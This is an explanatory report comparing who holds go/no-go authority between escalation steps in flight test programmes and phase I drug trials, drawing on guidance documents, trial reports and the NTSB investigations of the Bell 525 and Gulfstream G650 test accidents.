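# Go/no-go authority between escalation steps in flight testing and phase I drug trials

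## The decision between one test step and the next

Test pilots with a new aircraft and physicians with a new drug can't find out where the danger begins without moving towards it, so they raise the speed or dose a little at a time and review what happened before going further. Each planned increase is an escalation step. Somebody has to make go/no-go decisions around every step, which means deciding whether to start it, continue it, move up to the next one, or resume after a stop. People in both fields have written a good deal about who should make these decisions and on what evidence, much of it after a test had killed or injured someone.

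AI training belongs in the comparison because developers now pause and restart training runs for safety reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Some people also propose formal gates between training runs.

### Flying a little faster each time

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which it flies safely. For a new design, engineers have only calculated that range, so the team finds the real limits through envelope expansion, which means flying at progressively more demanding conditions. One example is a series of flights at rising airspeed to check for flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can tear the structure apart within seconds. The crew begins at a speed well inside the predicted limit, holds it steady, and shakes the structure with a sharp tap on the controls or a device in the wing. Instruments radio the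 response to engineers on the ground, who measure how quickly the shaking dies away. If it dies away about as fast as predicted, the crew may go a little faster. If it takes longer, the margin is shrinking sooner than expected, and the shaking might not die away at the next speed.

After a Gulfstream business jet crashed during testing in 2011, a group of test pilots' and engineers' societies wrote the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017). It uses the term "control gate" for a planned review between one set of results and the next set of flights. At the gate, specialists compare the results with the predictions and check that the analysis is complete before the team goes on to any test that depends on it. If there is a surprise, the safety review board, which independently reviews the test's safety plan, also has to meet again.

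### Going up dose by dose

Phase I is the stage at which a new drug is first given to people. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), phase I studies of a drug generally involve 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, and one of their aims is to learn which side effects come with increasing doses. Many of these studies are ascending-dose trials, in which participants are grouped into cohorts by dose level and each cohort receives a higher dose than the one before.

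*Phase I dose-ascending, safety, and pharmacokinetics study of APC148* (Bolstad, Hovland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. APC148 is a compound meant to restore the effectiveness of existing antibiotics against resistant bacteria. Between September 2024 and March 2025, a single centre in Sweden gave 46 healthy adults one three-hour infusion each, in six cohorts at 50, 150, 300, 450, 650 and 760 mg. The lowest cohort had six people and the others eight, with two on placebo in each. Staff first dosed two people in each cohort, called sentinels, one with the drug and one with placebo, so that a severe reaction would affect one person instead of everyone receiving the drug. After each cohort, a safety review committee examined the safety data and drug levels before the trial moved to the next dose. At 650 mg one participant came close to the estimated maximum exposure, so the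 trial team made the last increase smaller than planned, at 110 mg compared with 200 mg for the previous one. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

In the same trial, several urine samples at 450 mg went beyond the range of the validated laboratory method, and the team switched to an exploratory one. From that cohort on, the kidneys appeared to clear the drug slightly faster. Bolstad and colleagues attribute this more to the new method than to the dose, and they have a decent argument, since clearance from the blood had hardly changed. Still, a step up can take a test past the range of its instruments, and a change in the readings may then come from either the step itself or the new way of measuring.

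### Sponsor, investigator and contractor

The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution that initiates it and takes responsibility for it, but under US rules an investigator conducts it. The investigator is the person, normally a physician, under whose immediate direction participants get the drug. If a team does the work, its leader is the principal investigator. A contract research organisation (CRO) is a firm that takes over some of the sponsor's obligations for a fee, such as designing or monitoring the trial, and many CROs also run the clinic. The regulations describe a CRO as an "independent contractor", which is its status under contract law, but it still has a commercial reason to keep the sponsor satisfied.

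*Single Ascending-Dose Study To Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of Sutezolid* describes a trial of an experimental antibiotic. Worldwide Clinical Trials, a contract research organization, ran the trial at its San Antonio site. The trial moved to a higher dose only after the sponsor and the principal investigator had agreed.

### Four decisions

"The decision to proceed" covers four decisions, which differ a lot in how much time and information the decider has.

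The decision to start a step is the slow one, since nothing has happened yet and there is time to argue. For the first step, all the evidence is prediction from models, simulators and animal studies. The Flight Test Safety Committee would have an executive-level board of "grey beards" make the final decision on riskier tests and accept, on the company's behalf, any risk that remains after precautions. In drug trials, the good clinical practice guideline of ICH, the body through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules, requires an ethics committee to approve the protocol before anyone enrols. The protocol sets out how the trial will run, and the approval generally covers a whole series of doses. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the protocol states a maximum exposure for each part of the trial, and the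 sponsor needs a new approval to exceed it.

The decision to stop during a step may have to be made within seconds, which is too fast for a board to meet. The Flight Test Safety Committee therefore wants every member of the test team to be free to call off a test, and obliged to do it if they doubt the safety margin. Stop criteria are most useful during a step. A stop criterion is a condition that the team writes down beforehand and that ends or suspends the step as soon as it is met, such as a vibration that dies away more slowly than a set value, or one serious adverse reaction in a healthy volunteer. A pilot who slows down in time usually regains the safety margin, but a physician can't take back a tablet that a volunteer has swallowed. For intravenous drugs, the European Medicines Agency suggests that a slow infusion may be better than a quick injection, because staff can turn an infusion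 off.

Unlike the decision to start, the decision to move to the next speed or dose can draw on results from real flights or from people given the drug. The next step is already in the plan, but the plan was based on a guess about those results, so approving the step shouldn't be a formality. In MHRA's *Dose Escalation* (2018), an inspector at the UK medicines regulator insists that giving people a higher dose is a safety decision in its own right, which the sponsor and principal investigator should base on accurate data and record in writing. The purpose of such a review is to allow changes like the smaller last step in the APC148 trial.

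Resuming after a stop probably gets the least attention of the four, though it deserves the most. Whoever wants to restart needs an explanation of what went wrong, and will be tempted to accept the first one that lets work continue. The European Medicines Agency lets a sponsor restart without a formal amendment to the protocol if the review's conclusion falls fully within conditions written beforehand for that stop criterion. The agency also forbids repeating any dose whose results met a rule for stopping the escalation. The trial may add another cohort only at a lower or intermediate dose, and only if the protocol provides for it.

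### Advising, deciding, vetoing

A person involved in these decisions may have the power to advise, decide or veto. An adviser recommends a course that someone else is free to ignore, while a decision-maker settles the matter. Someone with a veto can stop the test or keep it from going further, but cannot make it go ahead.

A committee's name is a poor guide to whether it decides on dose increases or only advises on them. In *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study*, a trial in newborns with brain injury, a data and safety monitoring board reviews each dose level and then advises a steering committee on whether to go higher. In *A phase 1, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose escalation study*, an Australian trial of the experimental drug SHR-1905, a safety monitoring committee decided on each increase itself. The independent data monitoring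 committees common in larger trials are advisory. As defined in *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, such a committee recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial.

The Australian trial is also an example of dividing decisions between different people. Each cohort had ten members. The investigator and the sponsor reviewed the two sentinels 48 hours after dosing and cleared the remaining eight. The committee decided only whether to move to the next dose level, using at least 15 days of safety data from the cohort below.

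More parties can stop testing than can approve the next step. Under ICH guidance, an investigator can suspend work on a trial without the sponsor's prior agreement, but must then give the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulators a detailed explanation. The ethics committee can suspend its approval. A participant can withdraw at any time, though this stops only that person's dosing. In flight testing, the Flight Test Safety Committee recommends an independent safety officer with the authority to stop testing. Where two parties must agree before a dose is raised, as in the sutezolid trial, either can block the increase.

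Formal power is the starting point for working out who decides, but it doesn't settle how people will behave. An adviser whom the sponsor has never overruled may in practice make the decision, and a veto may be worth very little if using it would lose its holder the next contract.

### Those who know the test and those who are free of it

The person best able to judge a step usually has a stake in it, which makes the decision harder. The engineer who has worked on the aircraft for two years, and can tell a faulty sensor from a real vibration, also has a delivery date to meet. The physician who examined the volunteers this morning may work in a clinic that depends on sponsors' fees. The Flight Test Safety Committee counts schedule pressure, requests from marketing and production problems among the everyday conditions of a test organisation. These pressures can matter even when everyone is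 honest, because an odd reading nearly always has some harmless explanation, and people who want the test to go on are likely to accept it a little sooner.

Bringing in an outsider, the natural remedy, still leaves the decision dependent on what the insiders send and when they send it. UK inspectors found cases where adverse events in a clinic's own records had never reached the data listings that the dose committee used. In other cases, important laboratory results and heart tracings were missing. Because of such gaps, according to the MHRA, some trials missed a stop criterion in their own protocol and the dose went up when it should have stopped, and a fully independent committee with the same listings would have made the same mistake.

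It is no longer clear who counts as an insider. When one clinic ran the whole trial, the principal investigator knew every participant and controlled all the data. In a trial across several clinics, each investigator can vouch only for their own patients, and the sponsor or the CRO holds the full data set. The most complete knowledge of the trial has therefore moved towards the sponsor, which has the most money at stake.

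Neither field has responded by handing the decision to a complete outsider. The Flight Test Safety Committee envisions a safety officer who works for the manufacturer but reports to upper management. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to document each committee member's relation to the sponsor and to consider including experts from outside the study. Asking sponsors only to consider outside experts is weak for a regulator, but perhaps sensible, since outsiders can't see some of what insiders can.

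### Five questions

These questions make it possible to compare one arrangement with another, whether in a control room, a clinic or an AI company.

1. **Who decides, and who employs them?** Published accounts are often vague on this. Bolstad and colleagues report that a safety review committee examined the data before each decision to escalate, but they don't say who sat on it or who then made the decision.

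2. **What must they have seen?** For a dose increase, MHRA expects all the data from everyone in the cohort unless the protocol sets a different minimum. Time matters as much as completeness. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a protocol that requires 48 hours of safety data per person, followed by a significant event on day seven. For that reason the agency wants each review to cover all the earlier cohorts again.

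3. **What did they write down beforehand?** A stop criterion that predates the step spares people from having to work out how bad is too bad at the moment when they would most like to continue. It also lets an outsider check afterwards whether they kept to it.

4. **What happens if nobody decides?** The answer can be different within a single test. Between cohorts, the European Medicines Agency wants a written conclusion from the review group before the trial may progress, so a committee that fails to meet has in effect stopped the trial. During a flight it is the reverse: the crew flies on until somebody makes the call.

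5. **Who may restart?** Two trial protocols from outside phase I show how far apart the answers can be. In *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, a South Korean trial with anxious athletes, the university's ethics board must approve any resumption of enrolment after a stop. In *The SURV1VE trial*, which compares two ways of resuscitating newborns, the sponsor/principal investigator can lift a suspension once the corrective actions are in place, and then notifies the ethics committees and sends them the supporting data.

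## Stopping a test point in flight

A test flight consists of test points, each a planned condition or manoeuvre, such as holding a set airspeed while engineers measure a vibration. A test point ends when the crew completes it or somebody calls it off, usually by radio.

### Who watches what

*Test Control and Conduct* (2019) sets out each person's role during a test flight at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the US Air Force's main centre for flight testing. The test pilot flies the manoeuvre and is responsible for operating the aircraft safely. Engineers in a control room on the ground each watch the live measurements for their own discipline, and warn the test conductor if a critical value nears its limit or a sensor stops working. The test conductor does most of the talking to the crew and clears the pilot from one point to the next. The test director ranks above the conductor, supervises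 the room and has an emergency line to the pilot. On some flights a chase pilot flies nearby, inspects the test aircraft between points and helps if something goes wrong.

The pilot and the control room each see only part of what is happening. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Tutorial Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2*, a session on how crews share work and information, a test pilot and a test director described a flight in a hybrid-electric aircraft. The control room saw that a generator bearing was hot. The specialists thought the flight could continue, but the director wasn't comfortable and ordered the aircraft to return. On the way back, the pilot heard a vibration he had never heard before. He lowered his visor in case parts came through the firewall, but he didn't tell the control room. About a minute later, the turbine failed because a tiny piece of debris had blocked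 its oil supply, a fault unrelated to the generator. The crew landed on battery power. Although the director had stopped the test over a different fault, it was still a good decision because the aircraft was already heading home when the turbine failed.

### What the test card sets in advance

The crew flies from test cards, which list the points in order with the numbers for each. Edwards requires a card to give the starting conditions, the relevant aircraft limits, the range for acceptable data, the go/no-go criteria and the recovery procedure. It must also give tolerances for each manoeuvre, beyond which somebody calls "terminate", "abort" or "knock it off". For a point at 300 knots, for instance, a card might set 295 to 305 knots as the range for acceptable data and 315 knots as the limit for protecting the aircraft. The crew would end the attempt if the speed left that range and recover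 immediately if it reached 315.

Some conditions end the test or the flight regardless of what the test card allows. At Edwards, the team must stop if it can no longer monitor a safety parameter named in the safety plan, or if analysis suggests that the next point may exceed a limit. It must also stop if the aircraft exceeds a limit, or if the pilot or test director believes an unexpected event compromises safety. The first two conditions can apply before anything has gone wrong with the aircraft, for example if a monitoring screen goes blank.

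A limit can be useful even when nothing special happens at that number. One instructor at the tutorial recalled a student who said in the briefing that he didn't intend to exceed 350 knots. The student flew superbly, then rolled inverted at 13,000 feet and let the nose keep falling. In a minor example of the tendency to carry on as planned, the instructor kept thinking of charitable explanations until the airspeed reached 350. He called out the number, got no sensible answer and took the controls. By then the aircraft was pointing 80 degrees down at about 420 knots, and it levelled out at roughly 1,500 feet. He thinks he would have acted too late without the briefed limit, which gave him something to check that didn't depend on his opinion of the student.

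### The same call with different meanings

At Edwards, "terminate" means that continuing won't produce the desired result, and the crew simply stops the test point. "Abort" means that the manoeuvre is about to exceed its planned limits, and the crew must begin the planned recovery immediately. "Knock it off" means that a dangerous situation is developing, and every aircraft taking part must stop manoeuvring, get into safe flight, separate its path from the others' paths and work out where everyone is.

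In the USAF Test Pilot School's *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test*, "knock it off" means that someone has a safety-of-flight concern, so the crew ends testing and returns to normal flight. But in the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, the same words mean stopping a test by normal means when there is no safety concern, for example because the data have dropped out. The crew needn't change its flight condition. The voluntary standard in MFTC's *Standard Calls for Flight Test Crews* avoids this ambiguity by using "stop test" for the ordinary case and "abort" for the emergency. MFTC prefers "abort" partly because it has fewer syllables and is easier to say three times quickly.

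| Call | Edwards Air Force Base | USAF Test Pilot School | Society of Flight Test Engineers | MFTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Stop the point; it won't give the desired result | Whatever the team briefed | Destroy or disable the vehicle | No such call |
| Abort | Limits about to go; start the planned recovery | Usually a limit breach and a briefed recovery | Emergency; recover as soon as possible | Emergency; recover immediately |
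| Knock it off | Danger developing; all aircraft stop manoeuvring | Safety concern; return to normal flight | Stop by normal means; no safety concern | "Stop test" for a non-emergency stop |

These differences could kill someone if, for example, an engineer who learned the Air Force meaning calls "knock it off" because a vibration is growing, and a pilot who learned the engineers' society's meaning holds the speed and waits to hear what happened to the data. "Terminate" is also risky on a drone or missile range, because the person hearing it may have a destruct switch. Edwards therefore tells teams testing remotely piloted aircraft to pick another word for stopping a manoeuvre.

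No outside document can settle the calls for a particular flight, because crew members come from different services and companies and fall back on what they learned first. The team has to define its calls, and the response to each, in the briefing. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* also recommends practising them, both in the briefing and over the radio before testing begins. It advises that saying the wrong thing in the moment is better than saying nothing.

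### Stopping takes one person

At Edwards, the pilot, the test conductor and the test director can each stop a test point without anyone else's agreement. A range safety officer, if there is one, can also do so. This officer protects the public and answers to the wing commander and the chief of safety. Any other member of the crew or control room may recommend a stop to the conductor, and team members may direct the crew to stop and recover when flight safety requires it. The Society of Flight Test Engineers is stricter about who may call an abort over the radio. The call comes from the flight crew, the chase aircraft or the ground radio operator. Another person on the ground may make it only if the team arranged this beforehand and put that person within reach of a radio.

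This is narrower than the Flight Test Safety Committee's 2017 guidance, which recommends that everyone be free to call off a test. Ten people talking on one frequency would drown out the call that mattered, but restricting who may speak can also keep someone from reporting a problem. At the committee's tutorial, a participant described a crew that landed with the main hydraulics off and forgot to switch on an auxiliary pump for the brakes beforehand. An engineer in the back had noticed, but the radio was busy and he said nothing. The pilots found out when the brake pedals went to the floor, and they got the hydraulics back on in time. Afterwards the team had to ask who would make such a call and who was "empowered to make it".

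The crew obeys a call to stop before hearing the reason for it. In the USAF Test Pilot School's sample exchanges, one party makes the call, the others acknowledge it in turn, and the caller then explains. MFTC forbids discussion after an abort until the aircraft is safe. The caller must still give a reason, and the Test Pilot School lists failing to do so as a common error, because the team needs the reason to decide what to do next.

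Continuing requires more people to agree than stopping does, but not necessarily anyone more senior. At Edwards, the engineers judge whether the point was adequate and recommend repeating it or moving on. The conductor then clears the pilot, who can still refuse on safety grounds. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations* requires both pilot and conductor to agree to any manoeuvre that wasn't briefed, which must stay inside the envelope already cleared. After an ordinary "terminate", the conductor who stopped the point can clear another attempt, but after an unexpected event the safety rules at Edwards also require a report and an investigation.

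The imbalance makes sense because a needless stop wastes fuel and perhaps an expensive flight, while wrongly continuing can destroy the aircraft. Teams also build a chance to stop into the countdown. Under MFTC's standard, the speaker releases the microphone and leaves the count of "one" silent so that somebody else can call an abort.

A crew that hears nothing from the control room can continue the current test point but should wait for clearance before starting the next. At Edwards, the control room must clear each point in a planned build-up. Waiting burns fuel, though, and the USAF Test Pilot School warns that if clearance comes too late, the crew may already have started without it.

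### Seconds left in a dive

In spring 2009, test pilot David Cooley died when his F-22 fighter failed to recover from a supersonic dive after a test point. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016) describes how colleagues then looked for a better way to judge how late a recovery could begin. Pilots had relied on experience and rules of thumb. One rule limited the dive angle in degrees to the height in feet divided by 100, which would allow a vertical dive at 9,000 feet. But an F-22 pulling 9 g at Mach 1.6 needs about 13,000 feet to recover from a vertical dive, which surprised even very experienced testers.

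Time safety margin is the time an aircraft can remain on its worst-case vector before the planned recovery can no longer prevent it from hitting the ground. The worst-case vector is the lowest, steepest moment of the manoeuvre under the least favourable conditions the plan allows. Gray and his colleagues treated margins of eight seconds or more as routine and based the lower boundaries on pilots' reaction times.

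Demsher (2025), in *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, has a section on applying this at Edwards but doesn't work through a dive, so the following example uses Gray's figures. At Mach 1.6 an aircraft pointing straight down loses roughly 1,650 feet of height every second. If the recovery takes 13,000 feet, the height needed for a given margin is:

height = 13,000 + (1,650 × margin in seconds)

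| Margin | Gray's boundary | Height above ground |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Routine at or above this | 26,200 ft |
| 4 s | Medium risk | 19,600 ft |
| 2.5 s | High risk | 17,100 ft |
| 1.5 s | Exceptionally high risk | 15,500 ft |
| 0 s | Last height for the planned recovery | 13,000 ft |

Suppose the abort call begins at 19,600 feet, with four seconds left. The call takes one second and the pilot takes another to react, so the recovery starts at 16,300 feet with two seconds to spare. If the engineer had first spent two seconds convincing the conductor, there would be no time to spare. In real planning, the margin starts after the expected reaction time, so all of it is available for unexpected delays.

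The F-22 team had been starting Mach 1.6 manoeuvres at about 25,000 feet, too low for a routine margin in a vertical dive. It had planned to dive no steeper than about 45 degrees, and few people worried about what would happen if the nose kept dropping. After the accident, the test centre's leaders required planned and abort values for dive angle and recovery altitude at every test point that involved a dive. Edwards now also calls for the test card to list the worst-case angle, bank, speed, g and altitude whenever the margin is under eight seconds.

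The number's accuracy depends on its assumptions, and Demsher tells review boards not to rely on it alone. The example assumes that the pilot gets the full 9 g, but Gray points out that a flight control system may limit the pull to protect the structure. If the dive is still steepening, the margin can also shrink by more than a second for every second of delay.

### The Bell 525

On 6 July 2016 a prototype Bell 525 helicopter broke up during a test flight in Texas, killing both pilots. The crew was simulating the failure of one engine at increasing airspeeds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. Software imitated the failure by cutting the power of both engines.

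The last test was at 185 knots. According to Rotor & Wing International, the pilot waited the prescribed one second, then began to recover by lowering the collective, the lever that sets the pitch of all the main rotor blades together. AIN's *NTSB* (2018) gives the aim as bringing the rotor back to 103 percent of its normal speed. Rotor speed stuck at about 92 percent. According to the accident narrative on Plane Crash Map, the crew stopped lowering the lever. A vibration that nobody had anticipated began to build.

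About 12 seconds into the Bell 525 test, and seven seconds after the crew began to counter the loss of rotor speed, a structural dynamics engineer noticed the vibration and called "knock it off". The test director relayed the call to the pilots. Vertical's *‘Severe vibrations’ caused in-flight breakup of Bell 525 prototype during OEI tests* reports that the shaking reached 3 g in the cockpit and caused the pilots to move the collective involuntarily, which made the vibration worse. The chase aircraft's crew also radioed a warning about the rotor blades. Neither pilot replied, and they may no longer have been able to comply.

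The team could not have set a limit for an unexpected vibration, but it had predicted the rotor speed, and the actual speed had been below that prediction for several seconds before the call. A rule to stop unless the speed recovered within, say, three seconds would have ended the test point earlier, without anyone needing to know why the speed was low. It is uncertain whether stopping earlier would have saved the crew.

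Even then, the warning would have had to pass from an engineer to the director to the pilots. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Adverse Feedback Loops In Bell Crash* reports that the NTSB's contributing factors included the lack of a clear cue for low rotor speed and the lack of an automated safeguard in the test software. That software had cut the engine power, so it could in principle have restored it at a set rotor speed without waiting for a radio call.

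## The Gulfstream G650 accident of 2011

On 2 April 2011 a prototype Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico. The two pilots and two flight test engineers aboard survived the impact but died in the fire. On two earlier take-offs the aircraft had rolled to the right without a command from the pilot, and each time the team found an explanation that let testing continue. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) reconstructs these decisions from cabin recordings, interviews and company records.

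### A take-off with one engine at idle

Gulfstream was working out how much runway the G650 needed for take-off and what speeds its pilots should use. In the test that ended in the crash, the crew accelerated on both engines, pulled the right one back to idle at 105 knots to simulate a failure, and continued the take-off. The pilot began raising the nose at 127 knots, aiming for 9 degrees. The aircraft was supposed to reach its target take-off safety speed (V2) of 135 knots by a height of 35 feet. A lower V2 reduces the runway needed, and Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off in about 6,000 feet.

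The danger in such a test is a stall. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. If one wing stalls before the other, the aircraft rolls towards it. A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack close to the ground than higher up. Gulfstream's engineers knew this but underestimated the difference.

| On the accident take-off | Angle of attack |
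|---|---|
| Predicted stall well above the ground | 14.7° |
| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1° |
| Stall warning set to start | 12.3° |
| Actual stall | 11.2° |

The warning came from a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. It started 1.7 seconds after the right wing had stalled.

### The roll in November

On 16 November 2010 the team was looking for the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the runway. The pilot, who would also be flying on the day of the accident, raised the nose 3 degrees past the target. Just after lift-off the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down, and the aircraft climbed away safely. The crew repeated the test immediately, and it went well.

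The team discussed the flight informally afterward and decided that the pilot had over-rotated, meaning he had pulled the nose up too far. From then on, a pilot would need recent practice or some easier runs before trying the test. Later that month, the pilot from that flight showed colleagues the data, which put the highest angle of attack at 11.5 degrees. The predicted stall angle was 12.2 degrees, but nobody at the briefing considered whether the wing had stalled at a lower angle.

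The pilot had indeed over-rotated, which explained why the nose was high but not why a wing had dropped at an angle that was supposed to be safe.

### The roll in March

The problem recurred on 14 March 2011, this time with one engine at idle and the aircraft flown by the pilot who would later be co-pilot on the accident flight. The nose reached 12 degrees instead of 9, and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. While still in the cockpit, the pilots attributed the roll to a stall caused by raising the nose too early and too far. They practised the control movements, made a gentler take-off with both engines, and continued testing.

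After the flight, the engineer who led the take-off tests also worried that the aircraft had stalled. He reviewed the event with a senior test pilot. The angle of attack had been 11.5 degrees, and the engineer believed that a stall near the ground required at least 13. They therefore ruled out a stall and blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because the yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, had been switched off after an earlier fault. This reasoning was circular, because they used the predicted stall angle to dismiss the roll, which was evidence that the prediction was wrong. Gulfstream and the NTSB later calculated that the wing had stalled at 11 degrees.

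The senior test pilot did, however, suggest making no more of these take-offs until the yaw damper was working, and the test leader agreed. Take-offs with one engine at idle stopped for 19 days and resumed on the day of the accident. The pause was based on a wrong diagnosis, so the take-offs could resume once the yaw damper was fixed.

The team had also set its stall warning to come later. A week before the March roll, the test leader and the chief flight test engineer had raised the stick shaker's setting from 85 to 90 percent of the wing's usable range, because the warnings were spoiling test runs. The roll began at about 86 percent, so the shaker didn't go off, as it would have at the old setting. On 24 March the test leader told a planning meeting that he had also revised the stall estimate, assuming that the ground lowered the stall angle by 1.6 degrees instead of 2. Those at the meeting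 kept the new shaker setting. The head of the aircraft performance group said afterwards that she hadn't known the change cut the margin nearly in half. On the accident take-off, even the old setting would have triggered the warning too late, at 11.6 degrees.

### Who could have held the programme

The senior test pilot and the test leader could evidently stop the tests, since they had just done so over the yaw damper. The safety review board could have met again, but nobody reconvened it after either roll. About 30 people had attended its meeting in October 2010, where the test leader presented the plan and its hazards. The director of flight test, who had co-chaired that meeting, heard about the March roll only a few days before the crash. The vice president in charge of the G650 programme and the senior vice president for engineering and test said they hadn't heard about either roll.

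The people who knew about the March event disagreed about its cause. The test leader and the senior test pilot blamed the sideways disturbance. The director of flight test, the manager of flight test and the principal performance engineer thought it was another over-rotation, which they considered well understood. Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting such events in flight tests, so nobody had to write down one explanation and defend it to those who disagreed.

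The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not put the programme on hold either. It oversees the certification flights at the end of a programme, but its staff told investigators that it has no formal authority over a company's own development flights. Similar rolls during certification flights for two earlier Gulfstream models, the GIV and the GV, had led to thorough analysis, and Gulfstream's chief test pilot thought the FAA's involvement might explain the extra attention.

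The GIV had also scraped a wingtip on the runway and the GV had landed hard, but the G650 had touched nothing in either of its two close calls. People can easily treat such an escape as a lesson in technique, and participants in experiments on near misses do much the same. The NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said the two close calls "should have prompted a yellow flag", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

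### Chasing the target speed

The G650's excess speed on takeoff was a more persistent problem than the rolls. The aircraft was regularly above its target V2 at 35 feet, so it would need more runway than Gulfstream had guaranteed. Senior managers learned of this on 11 February 2011. Two days later the test leader ran a day of flights in Birmingham, Alabama, to try different ways of raising the nose. An abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column worked best, but 75 pounds is the most that FAA rules allow, and the aircraft still missed the target by about 3 knots, when the tolerance was 2.

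During those flights the test leader said that pulling harder would only make things worse. The pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster". Nobody formally considered raising V2, but he was right. After the accident Gulfstream recalculated the V2 for the accident take-off as 150 knots, 15 more than the crew had been aiming for.

The target was wrong because Gulfstream had set V2 at the legal minimum and worked backwards to the earlier speeds, using differences taken from an older model, the G550. Data from the November flights could have exposed the error. But the test leader was responsible for analysing those data as well as for planning and running the tests, and he finished his draft report only about a week before the crash. His supervisor had not yet reviewed it. The principal performance engineer knew this and wasn't concerned, because he thought the test leader already had the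 data he needed.

The day before the accident, the test leader told the team to aim for 9 degrees of pitch and to break off if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial take-off. The 11-degree limit wasn't on the test cards. It had to stop applying at some point in the climb, because the pilot would need a higher nose to hold V2, but the test leader didn't say when. Gulfstream's pilots and engineers later gave investigators different accounts of when the pilot could go past 9 degrees.

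The crew mentioned the 11-degree limit once, before the day's first run. They then completed eleven take-offs, all between 4 and 12 knots too fast at 35 feet. Between runs they discussed technique, especially how soon the pilot could pull past 9 degrees. On the tenth take-off the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off. An engineer in the telemetry trailer, where a ground team followed the measurements, radioed that the pitch was a little high. The pilot explained that he hadn't paused for long at 9 degrees because he was trying to catch the speed. The test leader was pleased because the excess speed had fallen to 7 knots, from 12 on the run before.

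On the eleventh run the pilot held the pitch at 9 degrees for longer and was 9 knots too fast. On the twelfth he didn't pause at 9 degrees at all. The right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground, and about two seconds later the wingtip struck the runway.

The team judged every run by its speed, so it treated a fast run as a failure to fix. A run should have ended if the pitch reached 11 degrees, but nobody in the trailer had the job of watching for that. The head of the performance group, who was there checking speeds, thought the test leader was watching the pitch from the aircraft. The test leader was already running the tests and monitoring the flight controls.

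### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB gave three reasons for the stall: Gulfstream's failure to develop and check the take-off speeds properly, the team's "persistent and increasingly aggressive attempts" to reach those speeds, and the inadequate investigation of the earlier rolls. It also named the company's management of the programme as a contributing factor.

**Schedule.** Gulfstream had until 28 September 2011 to certify the G650 under its original application, after which it would also have to meet newer safety rules. It had planned to finish this group of tests in November 2010 but had completed only half by then. Two days before the crash, the FAA's Atlanta office complained in a letter about the "overly aggressive schedule" and advised Gulfstream to be ready to apply for an extension. The director of flight sciences expected the dates to slip, but said that management avoided moving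 them because people would then "take it a little bit easier". Hersman called deadlines "essential motivators" but said they must still give way to safety (AINonline, 2012).

The link from schedule pressure to the accident is partly an inference. The NTSB described no occasion on which somebody chose to skip an analysis to save time. It concluded that the pressure "likely" contributed to the errors because Gulfstream lacked the procedures to counter it.

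Gulfstream's flight test manual assigned different engineers to run a test and to analyze its results. The company had last updated the manual in 1998, and its engineers no longer divided the work that way. The second engineer on the accident flight was filling in for a colleague, and it was his first day on these tests.

**Hazard review.** Gulfstream's test hazard analysis, the form that lists what could go wrong and how the team will prevent it, rated these take-offs as high risk. It gave a low probability to leaving the runway or hitting the ground. It didn't mention a stall at low altitude or an uncommanded roll, although the GIV and GV had both rolled uncommanded during tests. After the accident the company added the stall and raised the probability to "occasional".

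Gulfstream had no safety officer for flight testing. It had employed a chief safety officer from 2000 to 2002 and then abolished the post because, according to the senior vice president, there wasn't enough work. The vice president of flight operations, the safety review board's other co-chair, learned of the new shaker setting and stall estimate only after the crash.

### Gulfstream's reply

AINonline's *Gulfstream's Party Submission on G650 Crash Published* (2012) dates the company's submission to the investigation to 21 May 2012. In it, Gulfstream accepted "full responsibility" for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It also conceded that its "ambitious" schedule might have led to "a reluctance to challenge assumptions and highlight anomalous aircraft behavior during tests", an effect that is hard to distinguish from that of schedule pressure.

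Gulfstream suspended this group of tests until December 2011. It created the post of aviation safety officer, who reported directly to the company's president and oversaw a safety manager in each of three departments, including flight test. It also began comparing take-offs with a computer simulation at the test site. If the aircraft handled abnormally, Gulfstream promised to stop testing until somebody could explain the problem satisfactorily. The FAA certified the G650 on 7 September 2012, nearly a year after the original deadline. Gulfstream kept the 6,000-foot guarantee despite the higher speeds, partly by increasing the engines' maximum take-off thrust by 5 percent.

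### The guidance that followed

The NTSB made ten recommendations, three of them to the Flight Test Safety Committee, and one of these three led to the committee's 2017 guidance. The guidance recommends that companies of any size have an independent safety officer with the power to stop testing and a direct line to upper management. That direct line would have mattered at Gulfstream, where news of the rolls never reached the vice presidents in charge. Because the officer would still have to hear about a roll before stopping testing, the committee also wants companies to define in advance which events require the safety review board to meet again. It would hold managers responsible for how much work they give each person, a point it took directly from the G650 test leader's workload.

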